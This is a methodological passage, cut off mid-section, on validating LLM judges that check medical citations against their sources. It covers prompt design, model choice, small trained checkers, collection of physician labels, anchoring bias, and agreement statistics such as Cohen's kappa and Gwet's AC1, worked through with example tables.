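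The first result is more relevant to citations. A statement about a drug's dose doesn't have to repeat the rest of the guideline, so the judge should look for claims that the source lacks and ignore source content that the statement leaves out. If the prompt uses a vague term like "completeness", the judge could fail good statements for being short. However, Zhang's labels came from a mechanical rule and the supported answers were exact copies of the reference, so the test was easier than checking a statement against a real guideline.

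Worked examples are better supported by evidence. Seo and colleagues gave twelve general-purpose models nine solved examples, three for each of three labels, and tested them on 1,590 statement-document pairs from 14 datasets. Macro F1 scores rose for nearly every model, and the choice of examples made little difference. Macro F1 averages performance on supported and unsupported pairs so that the more common label doesn't dominate. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 88.7, up from 85.4 without examples.

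Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because it is hard to write an instruction that covers every borderline case. For a medical judge, good examples might include a missing dose, a result from the wrong patient group, and a paraphrase that should pass. The examples must not come from the pairs that physicians label for the test, or the prompt will contain some of the answers.

### Small changes in wording

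The clearest evidence on prompt wording comes from related tasks. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models spot invented references, using four versions of one prompt on 150 references: the standard prompt, a shorter one, one without the list of error types, and one that encouraged the model to say when it was uncertain. Compared with the standard prompt, the other three changed 17.4% of the verdicts. A single change of wording could move the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

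The prompt's wording can also change the kind of error a judge makes without changing its accuracy. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, given the correct answers. They tried a minimal prompt, a longer one, and a detailed one with rules and more examples. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or about 21 errors each. With the minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors (about 17 of 21) were wrong answers marked as right, compared with 52.4% (about 11 of 21) with the detailed prompt. The remaining errors were right answers marked as wrong.

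Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts because longer ones barely changed accuracy. For medical citations, the detailed prompt looks better, because wrongly passing a dose is usually worse than wrongly flagging one. Their result may not fully apply here, since comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than searching a guideline for evidence, and most of the study's reference labels came from agreement among the judges themselves.

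Comparing the judge's answers with physicians' labels validates only the prompt used in that comparison. If an evaluator rewrites the prompt after seeing where the judge disagreed with the physicians, the new version needs testing on statement-source pairs that the evaluator didn't use to revise it.

### Randomness and failed outputs

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. Evaluators usually keep it low so that the same pair gets the same verdict each time. Verdicts can still change with the prompt's wording, as they did in *HALLMARK* at a temperature of zero. Chung and colleagues used 0.1 because their compressed model, running on local hardware, sometimes repeated nonsense at low temperatures. When that happened, the software raised the temperature by 0.1 and tried again, up to a limit of 1.0.

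Repeating the same prompt and taking the majority verdict can reduce random variation, but not a consistent tendency to be lenient. No published experiment seems to have used physicians' labels to test how either temperature or repeated runs affect the judging of medical citations.

Combining different models is more promising, though the gain may be small. On the 100 pairs with consensus scores, three models matched the humans 62%, 70% and 73% of the time, and the label chosen by their vote matched 74% of the time. Jin and colleagues had dropped pairs on which the models disagreed too widely, so this sample can't show how well voting works on the hardest cases. Models can also share a bias. When Thakur and colleagues re-examined 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labeled about half of them "partial support".

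Some outputs won't be in the requested format. Zhang recovered every verdict in the main runs, but often had to extract the JSON from surrounding text. VeriFact restricts the model to a fixed structure as it generates output, and sends any output that is still invalid back to the model for repair. If a verdict still can't be recovered, the evaluator should record it as missing and report how many are missing. Counting these failures as "unsupported" would add false alarms, probably for the longest and messiest sources.

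### Choosing the model

Leung and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of citation judges. They used a long report on 25 topics, from neurology to beekeeping, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Eight models judged the same 624 pairs with the same prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no verdict and a reason.

The study measured performance with the F₁ score for supported pairs. If A is the number of supported pairs that the judge accepts, then

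F₁ = 2A ÷ (2A + false passes + false alarms)

A perfect judge scores 1. Unsupported pairs that the judge correctly rejects don't enter the formula.

| Judge | F₁ for factual support (95% interval) | Cost per verdict, relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 1.8 |
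| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 1 |

All the intervals overlap, and Leung and colleagues conclude that cost doesn't predict quality. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a seventeenth of the price. But the most expensive model scored highest and the cheapest lowest, and overlapping intervals don't prove that the judges are equally good. Only 18.4% of the pairs were supported, so each score depends heavily on about 115 pairs. Every model judged the same pairs, so comparing two models pair by pair might reveal differences that can't be seen from the separate intervals.

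Similar F₁ scores can conceal very different judges. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. Combined with their F₁ scores, these rates imply the following approximate counts:

| Judge | F₁ | False passes, of 509 unsupported pairs | False alarms, of 115 supported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 71 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 12 | 54 |

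F₁ scores alone are not enough to choose between judging models. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest F₁ of the eight, but a hospital that wanted to catch wrong doses might well prefer it to GPT-5.4-mini, while a company that wanted to spare clinicians needless warnings might prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

The study is a limited guide for medicine because it used one document, mostly about other subjects. Its planted errors, such as a changed date or a reversed cause, may be easier to catch than the ones chatbots make on their own. The six models drafted the reference labels, and the human reviewer saw those drafts when checking them. Two of the six, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, were also among the judges being tested, which may have helped their scores. Leung and colleagues didn't test other prompts, so different wording might have changed the judges' ranking.

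It may also be wise for the judge and the model that wrote the answers to come from different companies. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge. Under every prompt, at least 96.6% of its errors were false passes. They suggest that the model may favor answers from its own family, although it could be lenient with all answers.

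Evaluators should report the exact version of the judging model. Zhang recorded the names of the companies' models but couldn't establish which versions had been running under those names. A company can update a model without changing its name, so the physicians' labels may have validated a version that is no longer available.

### Small trained checkers

Instead of prompting a large general-purpose model, developers can train a small one only to judge support. Small checkers are cheap enough to run on millions of statement-source pairs, can run on a hospital's own computers, and don't change unless their owner changes them. In AttrScore, an early attempt from 2023, the best trained model performed much worse than GPT-4.

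MiniCheck, a later checker with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was trained on 14,000 existing inference problems and 21,000 examples generated by a much larger model. In Seo and colleagues' tests, it scored 81.2, while o1 scored 88.7 when given worked examples. MiniCheck did worse mainly on statements that required several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues then trained their own checker, ClearCheck, on 57,000 inference problems and 25,200 synthetic examples that combined facts from several documents. ClearCheck scored 83.8.

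Med-V1 is a medical checker with only 3 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues built its training set, MedFact-Synth, almost entirely with other models:

1. GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of a million articles in PubMed, and wrote one claim that each article supported and one that it refuted.
2. A search program found ten related articles for each claim, which gave about 20 million pairs.
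3. GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from −2 to +2, and the researchers kept claims whose articles had received a mixture of scores.
4. Two stronger models scored the remaining pairs. A pair stayed in the set if at least two of the three models gave the same score and the third was no more than one point away.

This left 1.5 million pairs, each with a written explanation. The small model first learned to imitate the explanations and scores. It then practiced on the same pairs and received a reward for each answer:

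reward = 0.5 × (2 − |predicted score − label|)

An exact match scores 1, a miss by one point scores 0.5, and confusing strong agreement with strong contradiction scores −1, as does an answer in the wrong format. This second stage added less than one percentage point to average accuracy, so nearly all the improvement came from imitation.

Med-V1's two versions averaged 72.8% and 73.2% on five biomedical datasets, about the same as GPT-5 and other large models. The models they were built from scored about 51% before Med-V1's training. A small checker is therefore a serious option for a hospital that needs to check citations in bulk.

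Med-V1's main limitation is that it was trained on titles and abstracts, and Jin and colleagues tested it mainly on those. Doses, exclusion criteria and subgroup results often appear only in the full article, so its accuracy on the details that matter most to a prescriber is largely unknown. Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on citations in published clinical guidelines and reviewed 100 that it had flagged as contradicted by their sources. They confirmed 32. Some of the others were false alarms that occurred only because the abstract didn't contain enough information to judge the claim.

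## Collecting physician labels

Prompted models and small trained checkers need the same test against physicians' labels. To collect the labels, an evaluator samples statement-source pairs, writes a guideline, trains the physicians, has several of them label each pair independently, and combines their labels into one label per pair.

For VeriFact, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, with three clinicians labeling every statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. Few evaluators can get that much clinician time, so it matters which pairs they choose to have labeled.

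### Drawing the pairs

The detection rate is the share of truly unsupported pairs that the judge rejects, so only unsupported pairs help to estimate it. The number required is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. For a detection rate near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 unsupported pairs.

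Nobody knows which pairs are unsupported until physicians label them. If 10% of pairs are unsupported, a random sample needs about 2,460 pairs to include 246 unsupported ones. Collecting three labels per pair at VeriFact's pace would take about 300 hours, and 90% of the labels would go to supported pairs. SourceCheckup's main test used only 284 pairs. If half were unsupported, a detection rate near 80% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

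A cheaper approach is to oversample the pairs that the judge rejected, since a larger share of them should be unsupported. Suppose the judge rejected 1,200 of 10,000 pairs, and physicians label random samples of 300 rejected pairs and 300 accepted pairs.

| | Judge rejected | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Pairs labeled | 300 | 300 |
| Unsupported, according to the physicians | 240 | 6 |
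| Pairs that each label represents | 4 | 29.3 |
| Estimated unsupported pairs in the whole group | 960 | 176 |

In the labeled sample, the judge rejected 240 of 246 unsupported pairs, an apparent detection rate of 98%. That rate is far too high because the physicians labeled a quarter of the rejected pairs but only one in 29 of the accepted ones. The evaluator corrects for this by weighting each label by the number of pairs it represents. This gives an estimated 960 unsupported pairs rejected and 176 accepted, for a detection rate of 960 ÷ (960 + 176), or about 85%.

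Even the corrected figure depends heavily on the six unsupported pairs that the judge accepted. A 95% interval for 6 out of 300 runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, which would put the detection rate between 72% and 92%. Labeling more rejected pairs would barely narrow that range. The evaluator needs more unsupported pairs from the accepted group. One way to find them is to run a second model on that group, oversample the pairs it rejects, and weight those pairs separately.

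Wu and colleagues also had doctors check 110 pairs from GPT-4 with web search, all of which the judge had rejected, and the doctors agreed with 105 of the rejections. This is good evidence that the judge's rejections were usually right. But a sample of rejections can't show how many unsupported pairs the judge accepted.

Results from balanced samples also need reweighting. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of machine-written reports with citations, in which GPT-5 mini judged 7,961 pairs that human assessors had not labeled. On a balanced sample of 1,000 labeled pairs, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. If "balanced" means equal numbers of supported and unsupported pairs, it got about 81% of each kind right. With the same accuracy on 1,000 pairs of which only 100 were unsupported, it would reject about 81 of those and 167 of the 900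 supported ones. Only about a third of its rejections would then be correct, compared with over 80% in the balanced sample.

These calculations treat every pair as a separate piece of evidence, but pairs from one answer are not independent. They often share a source, so one scrambled table can cause several wrong verdicts. A common approximation for the number of independent pairs that a sample is worth is

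n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of pairs per answer and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors within an answer. SourceCheckup's 284 pairs came from 72 questions, so m is about 3.9. If ρ were 0.3, which is only a guess, they would be worth about 151 independent pairs. VeriFact's 13,290 statements came from just 100 patients, so even a correlation of 0.02 would reduce their worth to about 3,650.

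Labeling a few pairs from each of many answers is therefore better than labeling many pairs from a few. Thakur and colleagues made a similar choice for TREC 2024. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the assessors judged only the first so that they could cover more topics. The results may not hold for later citations. When calculating confidence intervals, the evaluator should resample whole answers, with all their pairs, instead of individual pairs.

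### Writing the guideline

The physicians' guideline should define support the same way as the judge's prompt. Otherwise the physicians and the judge may disagree only because they had different instructions. The guideline also needs rulings on borderline cases, ideally visible to annotators as they work. In *eTracer* (2026), a project on matching answers to evidence, the labeling screen showed the definitions, borderline cases and worked examples.

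Evaluators also need a rule for statements with several citations. The RAGTIME organizers counted a sentence as supported only if every cited document fully supported it alone. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), four expert researchers graded cited statements about biology and could pass a sentence followed by two sources if either source supported it. A sentence fully supported by only one of its two sources would fail under the RAGTIME rule but pass under the other. If physicians label each statement-source pair separately, software can combine the labels under whichever rule the evaluator chooses.

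The hardest decision is how to treat background knowledge. Medical training helps an annotator recognize that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, or that a patient on warfarin is taking an anticoagulant. A lay reader might not know either fact. Physicians also notice when a source describes a different population or dose, such as a trial in adults cited for a child's dose, and they can spot nonsense, such as a claim that an echocardiogram ruled out an eye infection.

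Physicians' medical training can make their labels unreliable if they judge whether a statement is true or plausible instead of whether the source supports it. One summary in the VeriFact study stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. Septic shock is a common reason for intubation, so a clinician who relied on experience could easily accept the statement. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking a model's output against their own knowledge and gut feeling, which is sensible in a clinic but doesn't establish whether a source supports a statement.

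Some guidelines permit limited outside knowledge. The graders of biology statements could accept information missing from the source if it was no more advanced than undergraduate biology. A similar rule would be too lenient for physicians, who learn standard doses early and would have to accept many of them without evidence. A safer rule, consistent with the cystitis prompt, lets annotators use medical knowledge to interpret the source but not to add to it. For example, they could accept drug classes and unit conversions, but not a dose or cause missing from the text.

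A study can also require annotators to copy the supporting passage before they choose "supported". SourceCheckup's doctors could explain their decisions but didn't have to. Copying the passage takes longer, but it makes labeling from memory harder and helps anyone who reviews the label later.

The guideline should specify whom annotators can ask when they are unsure. The *eTracer* annotators first consulted medical databases, clinical guidelines or a language model, then passed unresolved cases to two clinical experts. Looking up medical information can clarify a term, but it can also lead an annotator to label whether the statement is true rather than whether the source supports it. Consulting a language model is riskier, because the reference labels may then share the judge's mistakes. A medical student later rechecked 30 of the project's 100 biomedical examples without seeing the original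 labels and found no errors, but this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

### Training and independent labeling

Training usually begins with a pilot in which every physician labels the same few dozen pairs. The physicians then compare their answers, and the evaluator revises the guideline wherever it allowed different readings. The pilot pairs should not be used in the final test, because the physicians have already discussed them.

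Hidden test questions can show whether annotators still understand the task once they begin the actual labeling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) mixed two test questions into each batch of 20 items for crowdworkers. They chose questions on which most earlier annotators had agreed, and the crowdworkers failed 11.6% of them. Physicians might do better, but they also get tired after reading many long sources.

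Each physician should then label alone, without seeing colleagues' labels. The VeriFact clinicians also saw one statement at a time, without the summary it came from, and did not know whether a clinician or a model had written it. This blinding was especially useful because all 25 clinicians were authors of the study. Each of them labeled every statement for 12 randomly assigned patients, using a searchable PDF of the patient's notes. Assigning whole patients spared clinicians from learning a new record for every statement, but one clinician's habits then affected the labels on all of a patient's statements.

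Some sentences are hard to understand out of context. In *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), which also covers machine-written reports, assessors saw each sentence alone but could open the full report if they needed it. They didn't know whether the sentence had a citation, so a citation could not make it look more trustworthy.

### Hiding the judge's verdict

Showing physicians the judge's verdict and asking them to correct it can save time, but it may bias their labels toward the verdict. In Thakur and colleagues' TREC 2024 study, assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology labeled 6,742 pairs from scratch and another 4,165 with GPT-4o's verdict in view. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see its verdict.

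The rise could come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But it could also come from a difference in topics, because the labels made from scratch covered 22 topics and the others covered 14 different ones, which may have been easier. GPT-4o gave a similar mix of labels in both sets, with no label's share differing by more than four percentage points, so a large difference between the topics is less likely but still possible.

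The study's counts also show where the match improved:

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor chose the same label from scratch | Assessor chose the same label with the verdict in view |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The biggest rise was for partial support, the label most open to interpretation, which a suggestion would probably influence most. Assessors who could see GPT-4o's verdict were still willing to overrule it completely. They chose "no support" where GPT-4o's label was "full support" in 6.3% of pairs, compared with 5.9% when they labeled from scratch.

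Schroeder and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which 410 crowdworkers tagged themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with a model's suggested tags and others without. The suggestions did not save time. On the same excerpts, GPT-4's F₁ score was 0.47 against the majority labels of workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's tags were identical in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the reference labels.

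An evaluator has little reason to risk influencing physicians by showing them the judge's decision, even though choosing themes is more subjective than checking a dose and physicians may be harder to influence than crowdworkers. Wu and colleagues asked their physicians whether the judge's decision about each pair was correct, which suggests that the physicians saw it and that SourceCheckup's measured agreement may be somewhat too high. For the next round of TREC, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes only fully manual and fully automatic support labels.

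### Rechecking the annotators

Hiding the verdict doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. Thakur and colleagues drew 537 pairs, about 15 per topic, on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and had an independent person label them from scratch. They measured agreement as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On pairs that the assessors had also labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the assessor 31% of the time (kappa −0.03). On pairs that the assessors had labeled with the verdict in view, the person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time (kappa 0.27) and with the assessor 37% of the time (kappa 0.07).

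Some of the assessors' errors came from careless reading, especially when the evidence was in the middle or at the end of a passage. One sentence stated that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage was almost identical, but the assessor chose "no support". Another assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles, although the passage did not support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on their memory of the topic. A physician might do the same with a familiar drug.

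They conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. The recheck is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, because it relied on one person and covered only disagreements. Rechecking only disagreements can raise the judge's score but never lower it, because it misses pairs on which the judge and the assessor made the same mistake. If the independent person's labels had replaced the assessors' on every disagreement in the from-scratch set, GPT-4o's match would have risen from 56% to roughly 78%.

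The recheck shows that many of a judge's apparent errors may be errors in the reference labels. Evaluators should therefore recheck a sample of pairs that includes both agreements and disagreements between the judge and the reference labels. The person rechecking them should see neither earlier label.

### Majority votes and adjudication

SourceCheckup had three physicians choose between two labels, which always produces a majority, and used the majority label as its reference. This label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, which makes a large difference to its reliability. Suppose that supported and unsupported pairs are equally common, and that each physician is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. A unanimous label is then right 99.5% of the time, but a 2–1 label is right only 85% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave the opinion of one physician.

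A split vote for "unsupported" is even less reliable when unsupported pairs are rare. If only 10% of pairs are unsupported, a 2–1 vote for "unsupported" would be right 39% of the time, because physicians have many more chances to mislabel a supported pair. The true figures will differ, since real physicians' errors are not independent and some pairs are harder than others. But even a few supported pairs mislabeled as unsupported can noticeably lower the measured detection rate, which is calculated from a small number of pairs.

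VeriFact used three labels, so the three clinicians reviewing a statement could each choose a different one. This happened for 478 statements, which went to two further physicians. If those two agreed, their label became final. If not, they discussed the statement with a third physician until they reached a consensus.

Statements with a 2–1 vote received no such review, although there were many more of them than three-way splits. Chung and colleagues report that 10,835 statements received at least one vote for "supported", 3,402 for "not supported" and 3,979 for "not addressed". A statement with a unanimous vote is counted in one of these totals, one with a 2–1 vote in two, and one with a three-way split in all three. The totals therefore imply that 8,842 statements had unanimous votes and 3,970 had 2–1 votes. There were about eight 2–1 votes for every statement that went to further physicians.

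If an evaluator only wants to know whether the source supports the statement, extra review is more useful for pairs with a 2–1 vote on that question. In a three-way split, two of the three clinicians have already judged that the source does not support the statement, and they differ only on why.

The reviewing physicians should find out why the vote was split. If one physician quotes a passage that the others overlooked, the label is easy to correct. But sometimes all three have read the same words and disagree about what a reader may infer, for example whether "high-intensity" statin therapy implies a 50% cut in LDL cholesterol. Forcing a decision in these cases would make the judge's score depend on who was on the panel.

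Pairs of statements and sources that physicians disagree about should have their own category, perhaps "contested". The evaluator can report the judge's results with and without these pairs, because only leaving them out would remove the hardest cases and make the judge look better. An estimate of the overall support rate still has to include them, and the evaluator can calculate it twice, counting them once as supported and once as unsupported.

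Published results should also show how the physicians voted, because readers can't tell from consensus labels alone how often they agreed. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, three experts rated the reliability of 268 references from DeepSeek. They were unanimous on 260, split 2–1 on seven and gave three different ratings for one, so majority voting hardly affected the result. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers judged whether 157 citations were genuine and agreed on 80.9% of them before resolving their differences.

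The most useful record is the full set of individual labels. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released each clinician's label, the later decisions and the final label for a revised set of 13,070 statements in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. Other researchers can recount the votes under a different rule and see whether VeriFact's results change.

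## Measuring agreement between the judge and the physicians

Once every pair has a reference label, an evaluator can compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. If both sides choose between "supported" and "unsupported", each pair has one of four outcomes, and all the usual statistics come from counting them:

| | Physicians: supported | Physicians: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | a | b (false passes) |
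| Judge rejects | c (false alarms) | d |

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of all N pairs on which the two sides chose the same label:

percent agreement = (a + d) ÷ N

Chung and colleagues used percent agreement as the main measure for VeriFact, and it is easy to understand. But it can miss most of what matters about a judge, as two made-up validations of 400 pairs each show.

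Table A:

| | Physicians: supported | Physicians: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 262 | 28 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 92 |
| Total | 280 | 120 |

Table B:

| | Physicians: supported | Physicians: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 350 | 16 |
| Judge rejects | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 380 | 20 |

In both tables, judges A and B each agree with the physicians on 354 of 400 pairs, or 88.5%. But judge A caught 92 of its 120 unsupported pairs, while judge B caught 4 of its 20. A hospital that saw only the agreement percentages would think the two judges equally good.

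### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates separate the judges at once:

detection rate = d ÷ (b + d)

false-alarm rate = c ÷ (a + c)

Judge A has a detection rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 6.4%. Judge B is worse on both counts, with a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. An evaluator needs both rates to correct a measured support rate for the judge's errors.

A clinician who sees a verdict needs to know how far to trust it. When judge A rejects a pair, it is right 84% of the time (92 of 110), compared with 12% for judge B (4 of 34). When judge B accepts a pair, the verdict adds almost nothing to what the clinician could have assumed, because it is right 96% of the time and 95% of the pairs in Table B were supported to begin with.

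Published papers use the vocabulary of medical tests for these quantities, and the same word can mean opposite things, depending on which label the researchers treat as "positive":

| Quantity | Formula | Name if "unsupported" is positive | Name if "supported" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | d ÷ (b + d) | Sensitivity, recall | Specificity |
| False-alarm rate | c ÷ (a + c) | False-positive rate (1 − specificity) | False-negative rate (1 − recall) |
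| Share of rejections that are right | d ÷ (c + d) | Positive predictive value, precision | Negative predictive value |
| Share of acceptances that are right | a ÷ (a + b) | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value, precision |

Leung and colleagues treat "supported" as positive, so their "false positive" is a citation that the judge accepted even though it doesn't support the statement. A reader used to medical screening might think the term means a good citation that the judge rejected. Chung and colleagues calculate sensitivity and specificity for each of VeriFact's labels. Their methods section gives "recall" as another name for specificity, although recall normally means sensitivity.

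*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also treats "supported" as positive. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, it reports a recall of 0.46 and a specificity of 0.92 for GPT-4o, which means that GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 54% of the supported ones. A small checker from the AttrScore project caught only 54% of the unsupported claims but rejected just 10% of the supported ones.

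Choosing between two such judges is easier with a single number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the judge's accuracy on the two kinds of pair:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

Judge A scores 0.85 and judge B 0.56, where random guessing would score 0.5. The argument for this measure concerns comparisons between the systems that write the answers. If one system truly has more unsupported statements than another, an imperfect judge shrinks the difference by a factor of

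J = detection rate − false-alarm rate

which is Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing. J is 0.70 for judge A, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 7. With judge B it would appear as 1.2 and probably disappear in the noise.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two error rates, but a hospital may consider one kind of error worse than the other. In one example, Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 83 break a safety rule. The first judge catches 63 of these and the second 47, but the first also flags 64 more harmless answers. The second judge scores higher on ordinary accuracy and F₁, while the first scores higher on balanced accuracy and is the one Collot and colleagues call the correct choice. That choice is correct for comparing systems, but whether 16 more catches are worth 64 more false alarms in a clinic depends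 on how much harm each kind of error does. A medical validation should therefore report both error rates, even if it also reports an average.

### Agreement on each label

Specific agreement measures how well the two sides agree on one label at a time:

specific agreement on "unsupported" = 2d ÷ (2d + b + c)

specific agreement on "supported" = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

The second formula is the same as the F₁ score for supported pairs. Agreement on "supported" is 0.92 in Table A and 0.94 in Table B, so it doesn't distinguish the judges either. Agreement on "unsupported" is 0.80 in Table A and 0.15 in Table B.

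de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, argue that this is the statistic clinicians need. It answers a practical question: if one clinician chooses a label, how likely is another to choose it too? They give an example in which two rheumatologists look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays and agree on 38. Agreement on "progression" was 89%, but on "no progression" only 56%, because the doctors rarely chose that label and often disagreed when one of them did.

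The same thing happens with citation judges. Goo and colleagues ran several automated checkers on 300 citations from AI-written literature reviews. GPT-4o and the AttrScore checker agreed on 92.3% of them, but their specific agreement was 0.96 on "supported" and only 0.30 on "unsupported". The published rates imply that one checker flagged 13 citations as unsupported and the other flagged 20, with only five in common. The comparison used no human labels, so it doesn't show which checker was right.

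### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Some agreement happens by chance. If the physicians label 95% of pairs as supported and the judge accepts nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if the judge never reads the source. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is percent agreement, written as a fraction. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sides chose labels independently but kept their own label frequencies:

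Pₑ = (judge's share accepted × physicians' share supported) + (judge's share rejected × physicians' share unsupported)

In Table A, the judge accepts 72.5% of pairs and the physicians call 70% supported, so Pₑ = 0.725 × 0.70 + 0.275 × 0.30 = 0.59. Kappa is then (0.885 − 0.59) ÷ 0.41, or 0.72. In Table B, Pₑ = 0.915 × 0.95 + 0.085 × 0.05 = 0.874. The actual agreement of 0.885 is barely higher, and kappa is 0.09.

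Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and 0 to 0.20 is "slight". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cutoffs were arbitrary. Even a high rating on this scale doesn't show that the judge misses few enough errors to be safe.

Kappa also does not show which kind of error a judge makes. In Leung and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had kappas of 0.58 and 0.59 on factual support, although GPT-5.4-mini made about six times as many false passes.

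The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (Pₒ − P_γ) ÷ (1 − P_γ), where P_γ = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the average of the judge's share accepted and the physicians' share supported. With K labels instead of two, P_γ is the sum of qₖ(1 − qₖ) over all labels, divided by K − 1. In Table A, q is 0.7125 and P_γ is 0.41, so AC1 is 0.81. In Table B, q is 0.9325 and P_γ is 0.13, so AC1 is 0.87. AC1 is therefore higher for the judge in Table B, which caught 4 of 20 unsupported pairs, than for the judge in Table A, which caught 92 of 120.

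A third correction, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), equals 2Pₒ − 1 when there are two labels, so it can't distinguish judges with the same percent agreement. It is 0.77 for both tables.

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, such as the judge's and the reference labels. Researchers usually measure agreement among three or more physicians with Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from their pooled label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle missing labels, which is useful if some physicians skip statement-source pairs. AC1 also has a version for more than two raters.

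These statistics should be calculated from the physicians' ratings alone. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa for four "raters": one human screener and three runs of the same model. Three of the six pairs compare the model with itself, so more consistent runs could raise the kappa even if the model agreed no better with the human.

### How label frequency changes the results

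Tables A and B differ both because judge B is worse and because its set contains fewer unsupported pairs. To isolate the second effect, suppose judge A keeps its error rates but evaluates 400 pairs, of which only 20 are unsupported.

| Judge A | 120 of 400 unsupported | 20 of 400 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 77% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Percent agreement | 88.5% | 92.7% |
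| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Specific agreement on "unsupported" | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 84% | 39% |

The judge is the same in both columns, but percent agreement and AC1 improve while kappa and specific agreement get worse. Only the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, because label frequencies alone don't affect them. These rates could still change in practice if the unsupported statements in the second set were harder to spot.

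Kappas from different validations are therefore hard to compare, even when the judge is the same. But the lower kappa in the second column does reflect a real problem, because most of the judge's rejections there are false alarms.

### The dispute over kappa

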